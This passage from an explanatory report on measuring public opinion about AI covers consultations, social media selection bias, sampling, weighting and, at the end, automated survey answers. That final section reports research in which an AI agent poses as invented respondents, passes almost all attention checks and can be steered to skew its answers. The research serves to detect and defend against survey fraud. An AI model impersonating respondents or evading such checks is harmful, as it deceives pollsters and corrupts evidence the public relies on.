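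Both sponsors had an interest in the answer, and each asked about the part of the issue that favoured its case. The results are compatible, since someone can accept that AI models learn from public web pages and still want the companies to pay. Together, the polls suggest that the public leans towards creators on payment, but not that only 3% would accept an arrangement like the government's.

### Counting votes or collecting arguments

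News coverage often treated the result as a poll. TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* said in its headline that "just 3% of the public" agreed with the government. The article also said that the government's option received the least support, although the exception with no opt-out received less. It credited the outcome to a campaign by writers' unions, music groups, artists and game developers, which suggests that the respondents did not represent the public as a whole. MusicRadar's *The government must now unilaterally drop its anti-creator, anti-business proposal* likewise said the government had been "advised by the public". Campaigners used the figure too. Complete Music Update's *UK government must rule out new AI copyright exception* (2025) reports that Ed Newton-Rex responded to it by calling on ministers to formally abandon the exception.

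The opposing view is that a consultation exists to collect arguments and identify the interests a policy would affect, so nobody should expect its respondents to resemble the population. The UK consultation did produce such arguments. Many creators thought an opt-out would be impractical, while some respondents in AI and research objected that it would be more restrictive than the rules in other countries and so would not make Britain competitive. The second objection deserves an answer even if only a handful of people raised it. Officials also recognised that the responses might not reflect all the sectors that use AI.

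The numbers seem to have had some influence. In March 2026 the UK government announced that it no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out. It cited the "strong views from the consultation", gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in the AI sector and abroad. It did not adopt the option that 88% had chosen, and said it would not reform copyright law until it was confident that the changes would work. In August 2026, replying to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, it said only that it would look at best practice on disclosing training data. By October the government had still not set out what regulation it intended, according to the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter from the chair of the culture committee.

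Dropping the opt-out was a reasonable use of the responses, whatever the wider public thought, because the scheme depended on rights holders to reserve their rights and thousands of them had said they did not want the scheme. The responses are much weaker evidence that voters want a licence for every use. The American government, by contrast, received thousands of comments about copyright and published a plan that did not mention copyright.

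An accurate summary of the British result would include who responded: "Of the 10,112 people and organisations that chose to complete the online form, many of them from the creative industries, 88% said AI companies should need a licence in all cases."

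## Reading opinion about AI on social media and online forums

Posting about AI online takes far less effort than answering a government consultation, and it produces more opinion than any survey. But an analyst who collects the posts sees only what is left after several stages of selection. People must have an account, find a community that discusses AI, be willing to post, and choose AI as a subject. The platform then ranks the posts, and few readers reach the ones at the bottom.

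### From the public to the feed

Requiring an account excludes relatively few people. In the UK, 89% of adult internet users were on at least one social media platform in late 2025, according to *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) from Ofcom, the communications regulator. Only 49% of those users posted, shared or commented, which is about 44% of adults online. The share of users who did so was 61% in 2024, but Ofcom has since changed its method and calls the trend indicative.

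Among people who do post, a minority produce nearly everything. Pew Research Center (2024) found that the most active quarter of US adults on TikTok made 98% of the public videos from US adults there. If the other three-quarters all changed their minds about AI, at most 2% of the videos would change. On Twitter in 2021, a quarter of US users wrote 97% of the tweets, according to The Star's *Study* (2021).

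Frequent posters can also hold different views from the platform's other users. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) used two large probability samples of Americans, who reported how often they visited and posted. In 2020, Democratic voters' share of posts on Twitter was about 45 percentage points larger than Republican voters' share. By 2024, when the site had become X, the Republican share was modestly larger, although users as a whole still leaned slightly Democratic. Many Democrats still visited but posted much less. Anyone using the posts to track opinion on a question that divides the parties would have seen a large swing even if nobody had changed their mind.

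Törnberg also found that people posted more about politics the further apart they rated the two parties. The surveys did not cover posts on AI.

### Self-silencing on Reddit

Posts cannot show what people decided not to write, so Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, surveyed members of political communities on Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities ("subreddits"), each with its own rules and moderators.

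The researchers needed topics that members considered permissible but might hesitate to raise. Existing posts were a poor source because they contain only what members had felt able to say. So the researchers gave the language model GPT-4 the names, descriptions and rules of r/politics and r/worldnews and had it generate 20 controversial topics for each subreddit, with two opposing views on each topic. They discarded seven topics that were unclear or one-sided, and three more after 46 active members reviewed the list. They then drew 11 of the remaining 30 at random. As a last check, 63 other members saw each generated topic beside four taken from real arguments on the subreddit and picked the one least likely to appear there. These members chose the generated topic 18.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

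Participants in the main survey named the subreddits they belonged to and the topics relevant to each. For every topic, they chose the view closer to their own, estimated how much most members agreed with it, and said whether the subreddit should allow it. The researchers dropped any view that the participant thought the subreddit should not allow. For each remaining view, participants imagined a discussion in which nobody had yet expressed it and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to express it from their main account. The final data consist of 439 answers from 58 people across twelve subreddits, including r/politics, r/conservative and r/changemyview.

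When participants thought most members did not share their view, they were likely to post it in 27.9% of cases. When they thought the majority agreed with them, they were likely to post it in 52.8%. (The paper elsewhere gives this second figure as 47.2%, which is probably the share who stayed silent.) Averaged across topics, people were about half as likely to share a view they believed was unpopular.

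Only about 25 percentage points of the 72% are associated with feeling outnumbered, because nearly half of the majority views would have gone unposted too. The 72% figure is also based on only about 110 answers from 42 people, who were paid to take part through the website Prolific and predicted their own behaviour in an imagined discussion.

Even a 25-point difference in posting rates can distort what a reader sees. Suppose 400 of a subreddit's 1,000 members oppose a new AI law, and everyone knows which side is larger. At the study's rates, 112 opponents and 317 supporters would post, so opponents would write 26% of the comments despite being 40% of the members.

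Ranking can add to the distortion. Although upvotes are anonymous, participants were likely to upvote 83.0% of the majority views they agreed with but 65.4% of the minority views they agreed with. In the same subreddit, a comment supporting the law would be expected to get about 498 upvotes and a comment opposing it about 262. Sorting by upvotes would therefore push the opponents' comments further down the page.

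Zhao and colleagues also compared the political leaning of links posted on r/politics with that of its members. Of the links whose news source had a political rating, 74.4% leaned liberal, while 58.6% of the 218 active members surveyed described themselves as liberal. Self-silencing may explain some of this gap, but so may the subreddit's rule that links must come from an approved list of outlets.

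Participants were more willing to share minority views in subreddits whose members they perceived as more diverse, and less willing where moderators removed a larger share of posts. For each factor, a typical difference between subreddits was associated with a difference of about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. Willingness had no detectable relationship with how included members seemed to feel. These results are fragile, because when the researchers treated the ratings as ordered categories instead of numbers, diversity and post removal were no longer statistically significant and inclusion became significant.

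The 11 topics were political and social questions such as abortion, voter identification and military spending. None concerned AI, and the closest to technology were drone warfare and fake news on social media. The effect of feeling outnumbered varied widely between topics. On affirmative action, people were about four times as likely to share a majority view as a minority one, but on drone warfare they were more willing to share the minority view. The effect for AI could be anywhere in that range.

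### Softened opinions and loud minorities

Some people post a version of their opinion that they expect their audience to like. Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026), in *Silence and Noise*, surveyed 390 social media users about their private and public opinions on six topics, including technology, and interviewed 20 users at length. People were less likely to express an opinion if they had a large audience, posted rarely or felt little support. Those who did speak often moved their stated view towards what they took to be the group's norm, and an analyst who counts their posts will record these adjusted views as sincere.

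The study assumes that people know how their public and private opinions differ and will tell a researcher. Its statistical model also assumes that audience size affects how often people post, which in turn affects whether they speak out. A single survey cannot establish that causal order.

An earlier mathematical model explains how a minority might silence a majority. Banisch, Gaisbauer and Olbrich (2020), in *How social feedback processing in the brain shapes collective opinion processes*, imagined two groups with opposite opinions. Each person can speak or stay silent. Speaking earns +1 when the person who hears it agrees and says so, −1 when that person objects, and 0 when that person is silent, minus a fixed cost for the effort. People learn from these rewards, and speak more often when they expect a positive one. For a member of group 1, the expected reward is:

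reward = *p*₁ × γ/(γ + 1) − *p*₂ × 1/(γ + 1) − *c*

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of each group who speak, *c* is the cost, and γ is the ratio of a member's contacts within the group to contacts outside it.

Suppose that group 1 is a third of the population, speaking takes no effort, and everyone mixes at random. Members of this minority then have one like-minded contact for every two opponents, so γ is 0.5. If everyone speaks, they expect a reward of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, while members of the majority expect 2/3 − 1/3 = +1/3. The majority therefore keeps speaking and the minority learns to keep quiet, as the spiral of silence predicts.

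If members of the minority become four times as likely to be in contact with each other, their γ rises to 2. When they are speaking and the majority is silent, each of them expects a reward of about +2/3. A member of the majority who considers speaking expects a reward of −1/3, because their allies are silent and the third of their contacts who belong to the minority would object. The majority, two-thirds of the population, can therefore remain silent indefinitely. Two other outcomes are also stable, depending on who was speaking at the start: the majority speaks alone, or both groups speak. When the minority's internal contacts are about seven times as likely as under random mixing, the minority always speaks, and the majority may or may not.

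Banisch and colleagues assume that nobody changes their opinion, that approval and disapproval matter equally, and that members of a group all have similar contacts. Their model has no moderators or ranking. It shows that the louder side in a forum could be the smaller one, but not how often this happens.

Some opponents of AI have the close ties to each other that the model describes. *Memes > Doom*, an analysis of about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos from 2026, describes artists and their supporters who share hashtags such as #noAI, encourage each other to commission human artists and coordinate requests to take down AI content. Videos that embraced AI still outnumbered those that resisted it by about three to one, so these opponents have not silenced the other side.

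### What posts about AI show beside surveys

No published study appears to have measured the gap between online and public opinion on AI by comparing a representative sample's answers to a question with the views on that question in posts from the same weeks. Kendall Roundtree (2024) came close by comparing a review of research on public perceptions with the sentiment of posts on Quora and Reddit. In describing that work, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) mentions concerns about jobs and AI in healthcare but gives no figure for the gap. The other evidence mostly shows how selection affects who posts on each platform.

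Early discussion of ChatGPT on Twitter came disproportionately from people likely to benefit from it. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets from the two months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They classified 51.0% as neutral and 30.6% as positive, which leaves 18.4% negative. Among the occupations they could identify, computer programmers wrote the most tweets. People whose jobs demand more mathematics were more positive, while people whose jobs demand more writing were less positive and tended to join the discussion later.

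The tone became more critical as the weeks passed, and Rauchfleisch and colleagues attribute this mainly to new participants. For example, if 70% of programmers and 30% of writers like ChatGPT, a discussion among 800 programmers and 200 writers would be 62% positive. If the mix changes to 400 programmers and 600 writers, it would be 46% positive, although nobody has changed their mind. The researchers compared early arrivals with late ones, which doesn't rule out that some early enthusiasts also became less positive.

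The three-to-one ratio in *Memes > Doom* is also a poor measure of public approval. Weighted by views, memes and visual effects made up 43% of the content that embraced AI, and without them the ratio falls to about 1.7 to one. A clip of AI-generated dancing animals counts as adoption, even though its viewers may dislike AI or have no opinion of it. The researchers found the videos by searching for words associated with positive or negative views of AI, so a different list of words could have produced a different ratio. The ratio also probably undercounts people who don't use AI, because they have no use of it to show on video.

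*Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative economy, argues that online discussion is more hostile to AI than the public because outrage attracts attention while most people quietly adopt the technology. It cites a 2024 YouGov poll in 17 markets in which nearly a third of consumers felt more positive about generative AI tools than a year earlier, and 22% felt more negative. But the poll measured change rather than overall opinion, and the essay does not compare the results with a count of posts. The argument could still be right about comment sections. One reader of *Memes > Doom* pointed out that an AI video with two million views may have a comment section full of complaints about "AI slop".

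Posts on one platform may therefore be more favourable to AI than the public is, while posts on another are less favourable, and nobody has established the size of either gap.

Reports of research on online opinion about AI often call Reddit users "the public". Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?* describes a study of hundreds of thousands of Reddit posts and concludes that the public is divided on how far to trust AI. The University of Rochester's *Who is more polarized about AI* uses "general public" to mean people who comment in subreddits that are not about technology.

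### Forums about AI risk

Some forums attract people who share a particular belief about AI. Many people join LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum because they worry that advanced AI could cause human extinction, so the number of posts on the subject mostly reflects why members joined.

Such a forum may exaggerate the importance the public gives to the risk of extinction from AI more than it exaggerates how many people accept that the risk exists. In 2023, AI researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reports a survey in which 59% of Americans agreed with the statement. Those who disagreed most often said that other problems mattered more, and only 23.4% of them rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. In other polling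 by Rethink Priorities, the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. The public was much less concerned about AI than about nuclear weapons or climate change.

Extinction is a rare subject on TikTok and YouTube. In *Memes > Doom*, extinction and similar risks accounted for 8% of the content that resisted AI, or roughly 2% of all the content that took a side. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public action. An official could wrongly conclude from a specialist forum that extinction is the public's main concern, or from TikTok that hardly anyone believes in the risk.

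The University of Rochester study of nearly 34,000 Reddit comments found that technology communities, despite their shared interest, were more divided over AI than other subreddits.

### Using forum posts

Forums can help a policymaker's office find arguments it has not considered. The videos about job losses in *Memes > Doom* often concerned manual and service work, while AI companies have mostly warned about office jobs. A poll with questions only about office work would miss that worry. The videos also show the words people use, which can help a pollster write questions respondents understand.

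Social media posts can also give early warning of objections. On 10 December 2022, a Twitter user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools. Writers, editors and art directors responded with objections about ethics and the value of creative work. Two years later, creative workers sent a large share of the responses to the British copyright consultation. Officials could have learned from the tweets who would object and why, long before they drafted the proposal.

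A few precautions make the posts easier to interpret:

1. Count authors as well as posts, so that one person who writes 200 times does not outweigh 100 people who write once.
2. Collect posts by date instead of popularity, to reduce the influence of ranking.
3. To measure a change in opinion, compare the same accounts in both periods, and report newcomers separately.
4. Publish the platform, dates and search words with the result.

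These steps do not reveal what share of the public holds a view. Weighting would require facts about the people who post, which platforms seldom provide. Rauchfleisch and colleagues could identify a country for only 45% of their 1.6 million users and an occupation for 31%. Even with complete profiles, weighting would not correct the error that arises because people who post about AI tend to be interested in it. To learn how many people share a complaint found on a forum, an office has to ask people who did not choose the subject themselves.

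## Choosing a sample for a poll on AI and judging who did not answer

A poll asks about AI among people who did not seek out the subject. How closely their answers match public opinion depends on how the pollster found them and on who did not respond. Most pollsters find people through random telephone calls, a panel recruited by post, an opt-in panel with quotas, or a link shared online.

### How people enter each kind of sample

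In a random phone poll, a computer generates telephone numbers and interviewers call each one several times. Everyone with a phone has some chance of getting a call, including people who never go online, but few answer. The response rate of Pew Research Center's phone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. The interviewers' time makes each completed interview expensive, and the results leave out people who distrust surveys or ignore unknown callers.

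Pew stopped recruiting its survey panel by phone in 2018 and now recruits by post. *Methodology* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pew draws random addresses from a Postal Service list that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and mails each household a letter with a small payment in advance. Pew selects the adult whose birthday comes next, so that the person keenest on surveys cannot volunteer. People who join then receive surveys regularly. For the February 2026 poll on AI, Pew selected 5,854 members, and 5,119 answered, 189 of them by phone. That is a response rate of 87%, but the rate falls to 3% after counting people who declined to join the panel or later left it. Polls from such panels sometimes publish only the first figure, so a reader should ask for both.

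These panels cost significantly more than opt-in ones, according to *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025). Pew offered each respondent between $5 and $15, depending on how hard their group is to reach. If everyone accepted, the payments alone came to between $26,000 and $77,000.

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, a study by Bick, Blandin and Deming of how many Americans use the technology, drew its sample from Qualtrics, a survey company whose opt-in panel has about 15 million members. The researchers had Qualtrics target its invitations so that the sample matched the country on gender, age, education, household income and other traits. A quota sets the number of respondents of each kind. If the quota for women under 35 is 120, the company stops accepting them once it has that many. The first volunteers fill the places, so the quota cannot make those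 120 women typical of women their age.

Opt-in panels have no meaningful response rate. For the German study of AI-assisted panels described in the first section, Romberg and colleagues invited 6,032 members of the survey website Prolific, and 1,201 completed the questionnaire. The resulting 20% is not a true response rate, because the survey closed when its places were full and the calculation leaves out everyone who never joined Prolific. Such samples are cheap. The average respondent earned about €2.70, at the German minimum wage of €13.90 an hour. The samples miss people without internet access and anyone who would not take surveys for that amount.

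Sharing a survey link is a cheap way to recruit respondents. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, the researchers posted their survey on social media, Reddit and SurveySwap, a site for exchanging survey responses. They also sent it to university email lists and industry contacts, and asked respondents to pass it on. They received 336 responses. Of the 212 members of the public whose answers they kept, 90% opposed letting companies train AI on public data without the copyright holders' consent, and 4% supported it. In the American YouGov poll described earlier, no answer to a similar question drew more than 44%. The countries and the wording differ, but much of the gap probably comes from who saw the link and cared enough to click.

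According to the same study, Pew's use of panel members causes "substantial response bias". Panel members are unusual, but Pew knows how many people it invited and how many it lost at each stage, whereas nobody knows how many people saw the link.

Even so, most studies of AI opinion don't use probability samples. In the review by Dreksler and colleagues, 18% of studies used them, 39% used quotas or other adjustments to make the sample more representative, and 43% made no adjustments. The review covers studies up to 2023 from a database of almost entirely academic work, so commercial polls may differ. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, examined 44 papers with public surveys on AI. Fourteen claimed representative samples but used the term inconsistently. A reader who sees "nationally representative" should therefore check whether the pollster drew people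 at random or only matched the sample on a few traits.

### How much accuracy opt-in samples lose

Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares three probability panels with three opt-in sources. In the summer of 2021, Pew gave the same questionnaire to about 5,000 people from each and weighted all six samples the same way. It then checked the results against 28 figures from official records and high-quality government surveys, on subjects such as voting, health and work.

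| Group | Average error, opt-in samples | Average error, probability panels |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 5.8 points | 2.6 points |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 11.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Hispanic adults | 10.8 points | 3.6 points |

The figures for young and Hispanic adults use 25 of the 28 comparisons. Even the worst probability panel was more accurate than the best opt-in sample, missing by 3.0 points on average compared with 5.0. Much of the opt-in error seems to come from respondents who made little effort to answer truthfully, which the next section covers. The large error for young adults is a particular problem for polls on AI, since young people use AI most and a pollster may want to report their views separately.

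All three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, even though the weights already adjusted for voter registration and volunteering. Two of the opt-in samples came within a point. People who agree to join a probability panel seem to be more politically engaged than others, and they may also have firmer views on whether the government should regulate AI.

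Yet the same panels were within 2 points of the official figure on about half of the 28 measures. The people who refused to join were missing from every estimate, but their absence badly distorted only a few. Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva found the same pattern in a 2008 meta-analysis of 59 studies that measured nonresponse bias. A survey's response rate poorly predicted its bias, which varied widely between questions in the same survey. A 3% response rate is therefore a reason to ask whether people's willingness to answer is related to their views on AI, but it cannot show on its own whether a poll is biased.

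### Comparing AI use and attitudes across samples

None of Pew's 28 measures concerned AI. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of AI attitudes, between two samples of people who had signed up for surveys. In late 2024, the researchers put the same questions to 1,099 American adults recruited through the polling company Ipsos and other panels, and to 1,510 recruited through Prolific. The Ipsos sample matched the census on age, sex, region, race, education and income. For the Prolific sample, they used the company's "Representative Sample" option, which does not set quotas for education or income.

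The Ipsos and Prolific samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions, even after weighting. In the Ipsos sample, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI (AI with feelings or experiences of its own), compared with 57% on Prolific. Prolific members also saw less risk in AI and had far more experience with it. Among them, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample.

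Pauketat and colleagues treat the Ipsos sample as more accurate. That is plausible because it matches the population on more traits, but it was not a random sample either. The study shows that two samples sold as representative can differ by 9 points on banning a technology, but not how far either result is from the population's actual views.

The German comparison by GESIS in the first section also found heavier AI use in the more selective sample. These comparisons are more useful than comparing separately published estimates of AI use, because both samples were asked the same question. For example, in an American probability poll from November 2025, 62% of adults used AI at least occasionally in their personal lives, according to the *AI Adoption Report* (2026) by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In another, from February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found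 that about half used AI chatbots. Most of that difference probably comes from the wording, because many people use AI in other forms, such as voice assistants.

### What a tiny correlation does to a large poll

The first section gave two formulas for the error in a survey, one based on people's chances of taking part and the other, by Xiao-Li Meng, based on whether they actually took part. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives the second formula from the first in a few steps.

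Let *R* be 1 for everyone who answered and 0 for everyone else. The average of *R* is *f*, the fraction of the population in the sample. The error in the sample's average opinion is the covariance between *R* and opinion, divided by *f*. A covariance equals a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing by *f* therefore gives:

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

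As before, ρ is the correlation between answering and opinion, and σ is the spread of opinion. The identity is exact and holds for any sampling method, as long as people answer truthfully. If some conceal their views, that adds a separate error.

If an opt-in poll has 10,000 respondents in a country of 260 million adults who are evenly divided on a new AI law, the fraction *f* is about 0.0000385, so √((1 − *f*)/*f*) is about 161. On an evenly divided question, σ is 0.5. If ρ is 0.0005, the error is 0.0005 × 161 × 0.5 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The poll would show 54% support with a published margin of error of about 1 point.

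In this country, a correlation as small as 0.0005 means that about 5,400 supporters and 4,600 opponents answered, out of 130 million on each side, a difference a pollster would hardly notice. That correlation is not unusually large. In Pew's test, an error of 8 or 9 points on turnout in a sample of 5,000 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.0008, if the weighted results are treated as simple averages.

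Meng also calculates how many truthful answers from a simple random sample would be as accurate:

effective sample size = *f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/ρ²

In this example, a random sample of about 154 people, all of whom answered, would be as accurate as the poll of 10,000.

Making the sample less selective helps a great deal. Meng points out that cutting ρ by a fifth raises the effective sample size by more than half, in this case from 154 to about 240. Recruiting more people in the same way would not help, because ρ would grow as the square root shrank, as the first section showed.

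A pollster cannot estimate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in it answered, and so needs outside evidence. One way to get it is to ask a few questions for which the population figures are known, such as whether people voted or have a driving licence, and see how far the sample's results are from those figures. This can reveal a bad sample, but a sample that passes may still be wrong on other questions, as Pew's opt-in samples were accurate on turnout and poor on much else.

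### What weighting can and cannot correct

Weighting removes bias only if, within each weighted group, the people who answered think like the people who did not. AI use is a good example because opinions about AI vary so much with it. The second and third columns of this table come from NORC's November 2025 poll. The fourth describes an imaginary opt-in sample in which frequent users are overrepresented.

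| Personal AI use | Share of adults | Expect AI to make society better | Share of opt-in sample | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 21% | 66% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Weekly | 16% | 50% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Occasional | 26% | 30% | 20% | 1.3 |
| Never | 38% | 19% | 15% | 2.5 |

Among all adults, 37% expected AI to make society better, but the opt-in sample would show 48%. Each person's weight is their group's share of adults divided by its share of the sample, so a daily user counts as about half a person and someone who never uses AI counts as two and a half. If each group in the sample answers as NORC's respondents in that group did, weighting brings the result back to 37%.

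But people who have never used AI and still sign up for online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than other non-users. If 29% of them, instead of 19%, expected AI to improve society, the weighted result would be 41%. The weighted sample would match the country exactly on AI use, but the result would still be off by 4 points.

Weighting also reduces precision, because the result then depends heavily on a few people. With these weights, 1,000 responses have about the same margin of error as 670 unweighted ones. Pew's AI poll had 5,119 respondents, but its margin of error of 1.6 points is what a simple random sample of about 3,750 people would give. Part of that loss of precision arises because Pew deliberately interviewed extra Asian adults and then gave their answers less weight.

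The vaccination surveys in the first section show how weighting can fail. In the Census Bureau's survey, people with no more than a high school education were 14% of respondents but 39% of adults, as Bradley and colleagues report. Weighting raised their share to 39% and matched the sample to the population on age, sex and race, but by May 2021 the survey still overstated vaccination by 14 points. Either vaccinated people within each weighted group were more likely to answer, or some respondents gave false answers. The panel recruited by post was more accurate, and 35% of its respondents had no more than a high school education even before weighting. Bradley and colleagues conclude that the panel's accuracy came more from how its data were collected than from later adjustments.

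Pauketat and colleagues found a similar limit for AI attitudes. The Prolific sample scored 0.25 points lower than the Ipsos sample on perceived threat from AI. Its members had more experience with AI, but adjusting for experience, exposure to AI, age, politics and other measured traits would have widened the gap to about 0.35 points, so the two groups differed in some way that the study did not measure.

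### Whether people who dislike AI refuse to take part

The German study provides the most direct evidence that attitudes to AI affect willingness to take part in surveys. As the first section reported, respondents who would probably join a panel in which AI supplies some answers viewed AI more favourably than the others. They were also more likely to be men and were further to the right politically, at 4.86 on an 11-point scale compared with 4.26 for the others. Education made no detectable difference.

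This result applies only partly to ordinary polls, because the invitation was about AI. When Romberg and colleagues asked the same people about joining a normal panel, 83% said they probably would, compared with 69% for the AI-assisted one. So of every 100 people asked, 31 turned down the AI-assisted panel, and at least 14 of those said they would probably join a normal one. They objected to AI answering on their behalf or to giving it their data to learn from, and a pollster who simply asks for their opinion might well get it.

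The study does not compare the AI attitudes of people who would and would not join a normal panel, which is the comparison needed for an ordinary poll. Its results apply most directly to surveys that use an AI interviewer or announce that an AI company will use the answers. An invitation to "a survey about artificial intelligence" probably falls between these two cases. It might put off people who dislike AI, or attract those who are angry about it.

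Different stages of selection can also skew a sample in opposite directions. Romberg and colleagues note that Prolific's members tend to be young, educated and left-leaning, while the members willing to join the AI-assisted panel were further right than the rest. The final panel might look politically balanced and still be too favourable to AI.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Neutral invitations.** If the invitation does not mention AI, interest in AI cannot affect who accepts it. The evidence is indirect. Earlier experiments found that people cooperate more with surveys on subjects that interest them, and willingness in the German study fell by 14 points when the panel involved AI. A pollster could test the effect by inviting half the sample to a survey "about AI" and the other half to one "about current issues", then comparing the answers. NORC put its AI questions in an omnibus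 survey, a regular poll in which different clients buy a few questions each, so few people could have joined or refused because of AI.

**Paper or phone options** bring in people who are offline, but usually only a few. Phone interviews made up 3.7% of Pew's AI poll. If those respondents differed from everyone else by 30 points on a question, leaving them out would change the unweighted result by about 1 point. The panel in the vaccination study gave tablets and internet access to members who had none, and these members typically made up 1% of its respondents. Neither study tested how much these measures reduced bias. Such measures matter more for a poll about older people or about public services moving online, where a larger share of the relevant group is offline.

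**Following up people who did not answer.** Suppose 500 of 10,000 invited people reply and 50% of them want stricter AI rules. The pollster picks 500 of the other 9,500 at random and offers them more money and a choice of phone or paper. If 200 reply and 40% of them want stricter rules, the first result was probably too high. If those 200 are taken to represent all 9,500, the estimate becomes 0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 40 = 40.5%. Several of the studies that Groves and Peytcheva pooled used follow-ups of this kind to measure bias. The method does not measure the views of the 300 who did not reply either time, and a later section explains how to set worst-case limits for them. A free but weaker method is to compare people who answered at once with those who needed reminders. If support for a rule falls steadily from the first day to the last reminder, it is probably lower still among those who never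 replied.

NORC's figures are a strong reason to weight a poll on AI use, since people who use AI daily are more than three times as likely to be optimistic about it as people who never do. The results from Prolific suggest that this weighting may not be enough. It also requires a reliable figure for AI use in the population, from a question worded the same way as the pollster's own, and that figure soon goes out of date. Between April and November 2025, the share of Americans who had never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38%. A pollster who weighted the November answers to the April shares would have put optimism at 32% instead of 37%.

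*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) applies the idea to a survey of AI users recruited through Prolific. The researchers estimated the makeup of the country's AI users by multiplying the number of American adults in each combination of age and education by the share of that group who use AI. They then weighted their sample to match. Weighting on age and education alone reduced precision only slightly. The results describe only people who use AI, and no independent count exists to check them against.

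A pollster with a limited budget usually does better to buy a few questions on a probability panel's omnibus survey than a long questionnaire for 10,000 opt-in respondents. NORC's November poll had 1,090 respondents. Opt-in samples are more useful for trying out questions, or for experiments that randomly assign people to different wordings, because the same kinds of people see each version. Even in those experiments, Pauketat and colleagues warn that a message that persuades people on Prolific may be less persuasive to the rest of the country.

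## Keeping automated answers out of online polls

Pollsters who use quotas, weights and follow-ups assume that a person completed each questionnaire. A language model can now complete one and take the place of someone who did not answer. If a pollster wants 120 women under 35 and software posing as young women fills 20 places, the quota closes with 100 real women and the results look complete. Weighting can make the error worse, because a false respondent who claims to belong to a group that rarely answers may count as two or three people.

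### An agent that passes the usual checks

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (*PNAS*), tested an AI agent, which is software that uses a language model to carry out a task by itself. The agent answered surveys as an invented person with a given age, education, income and party. The study covers 43,800 answers to 139 questions.

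Its best-known figure, a 99.8% pass rate, is based on 6,000 of those answers, all to 20 attention checks. These are questions that catch people who aren't reading, such as an instruction to pick a particular option. The agent failed these checks 10 times. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a language model but nearly impossible for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution.

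The agent named China as America's main military rival in 86.3% of runs, but in only 11.7% after Westwood gave it a one-sentence instruction never to answer negatively about China.

Westwood then took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated how many false answers would have put the other candidate ahead. The number ranged from 10 to 52, which is small because the race was close. A one-point lead among 1,600 people is 16 people, so 17 extra answers for the other candidate reverse it. Opinion on AI is often less evenly divided. If 60% of 1,600 respondents want stricter AI rules, adding 52 false answers against them would lower the figure to 58%, and reversing the majority would take more than 320.

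The study shows that automated answers can pass the usual checks, but it does not measure how common they are, and Westwood does not argue that they dominate panels. To save time, he generated the answers directly instead of having the agent type them into a survey website, so the results show little about whether its typing or its device would have identified it as automated. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* therefore overstates the tests by saying that he tried every detection method in use.

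### The objection that a survey is not a panel

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accept that automated answers are a legitimate concern but argue that Westwood conflates different problems. A person may ask a chatbot for help with a question, or give an agent a link and let it complete the whole survey. Running an agent inside a managed panel with no human involved is much harder. The agent would need an account with a believable history and would have to get past checks that compare its behaviour across many surveys. Westwood did not test whether an agent could do this.

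They also object that he withheld his code. He published the part that generates answers but, to prevent misuse, held back the scripts that enter them into a survey. Outsiders can therefore repeat most of his analysis, but not the survey entry step, which matters most to this dispute.

Two of the reply's five authors declare an interest. Andrew Gordon works for Prolific, which sells access to its survey panel, and David Rothschild used to advise the company. *PNAS* rejected the reply in May 2026, and the five authors published it themselves. Their distinction is still sound, but only measurements from real panels can show how much it matters.

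### How many answers are automated

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study led by Gordon, covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. The researchers detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks, and in 1% or less on every other platform. The responses they flagged looked more like output from old-fashioned scripted bots than from language models.

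In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon reports that Prolific's detector made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by people and 125 completed by AI agents. With a test that small, the detector could still miss about 2% of similar agents, and it might miss more of those built to evade it. Prolific also paid for the study. Westwood, who declined an invitation to take part, told Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026) that outsiders cannot verify the result because the company has not let them examine the tool.

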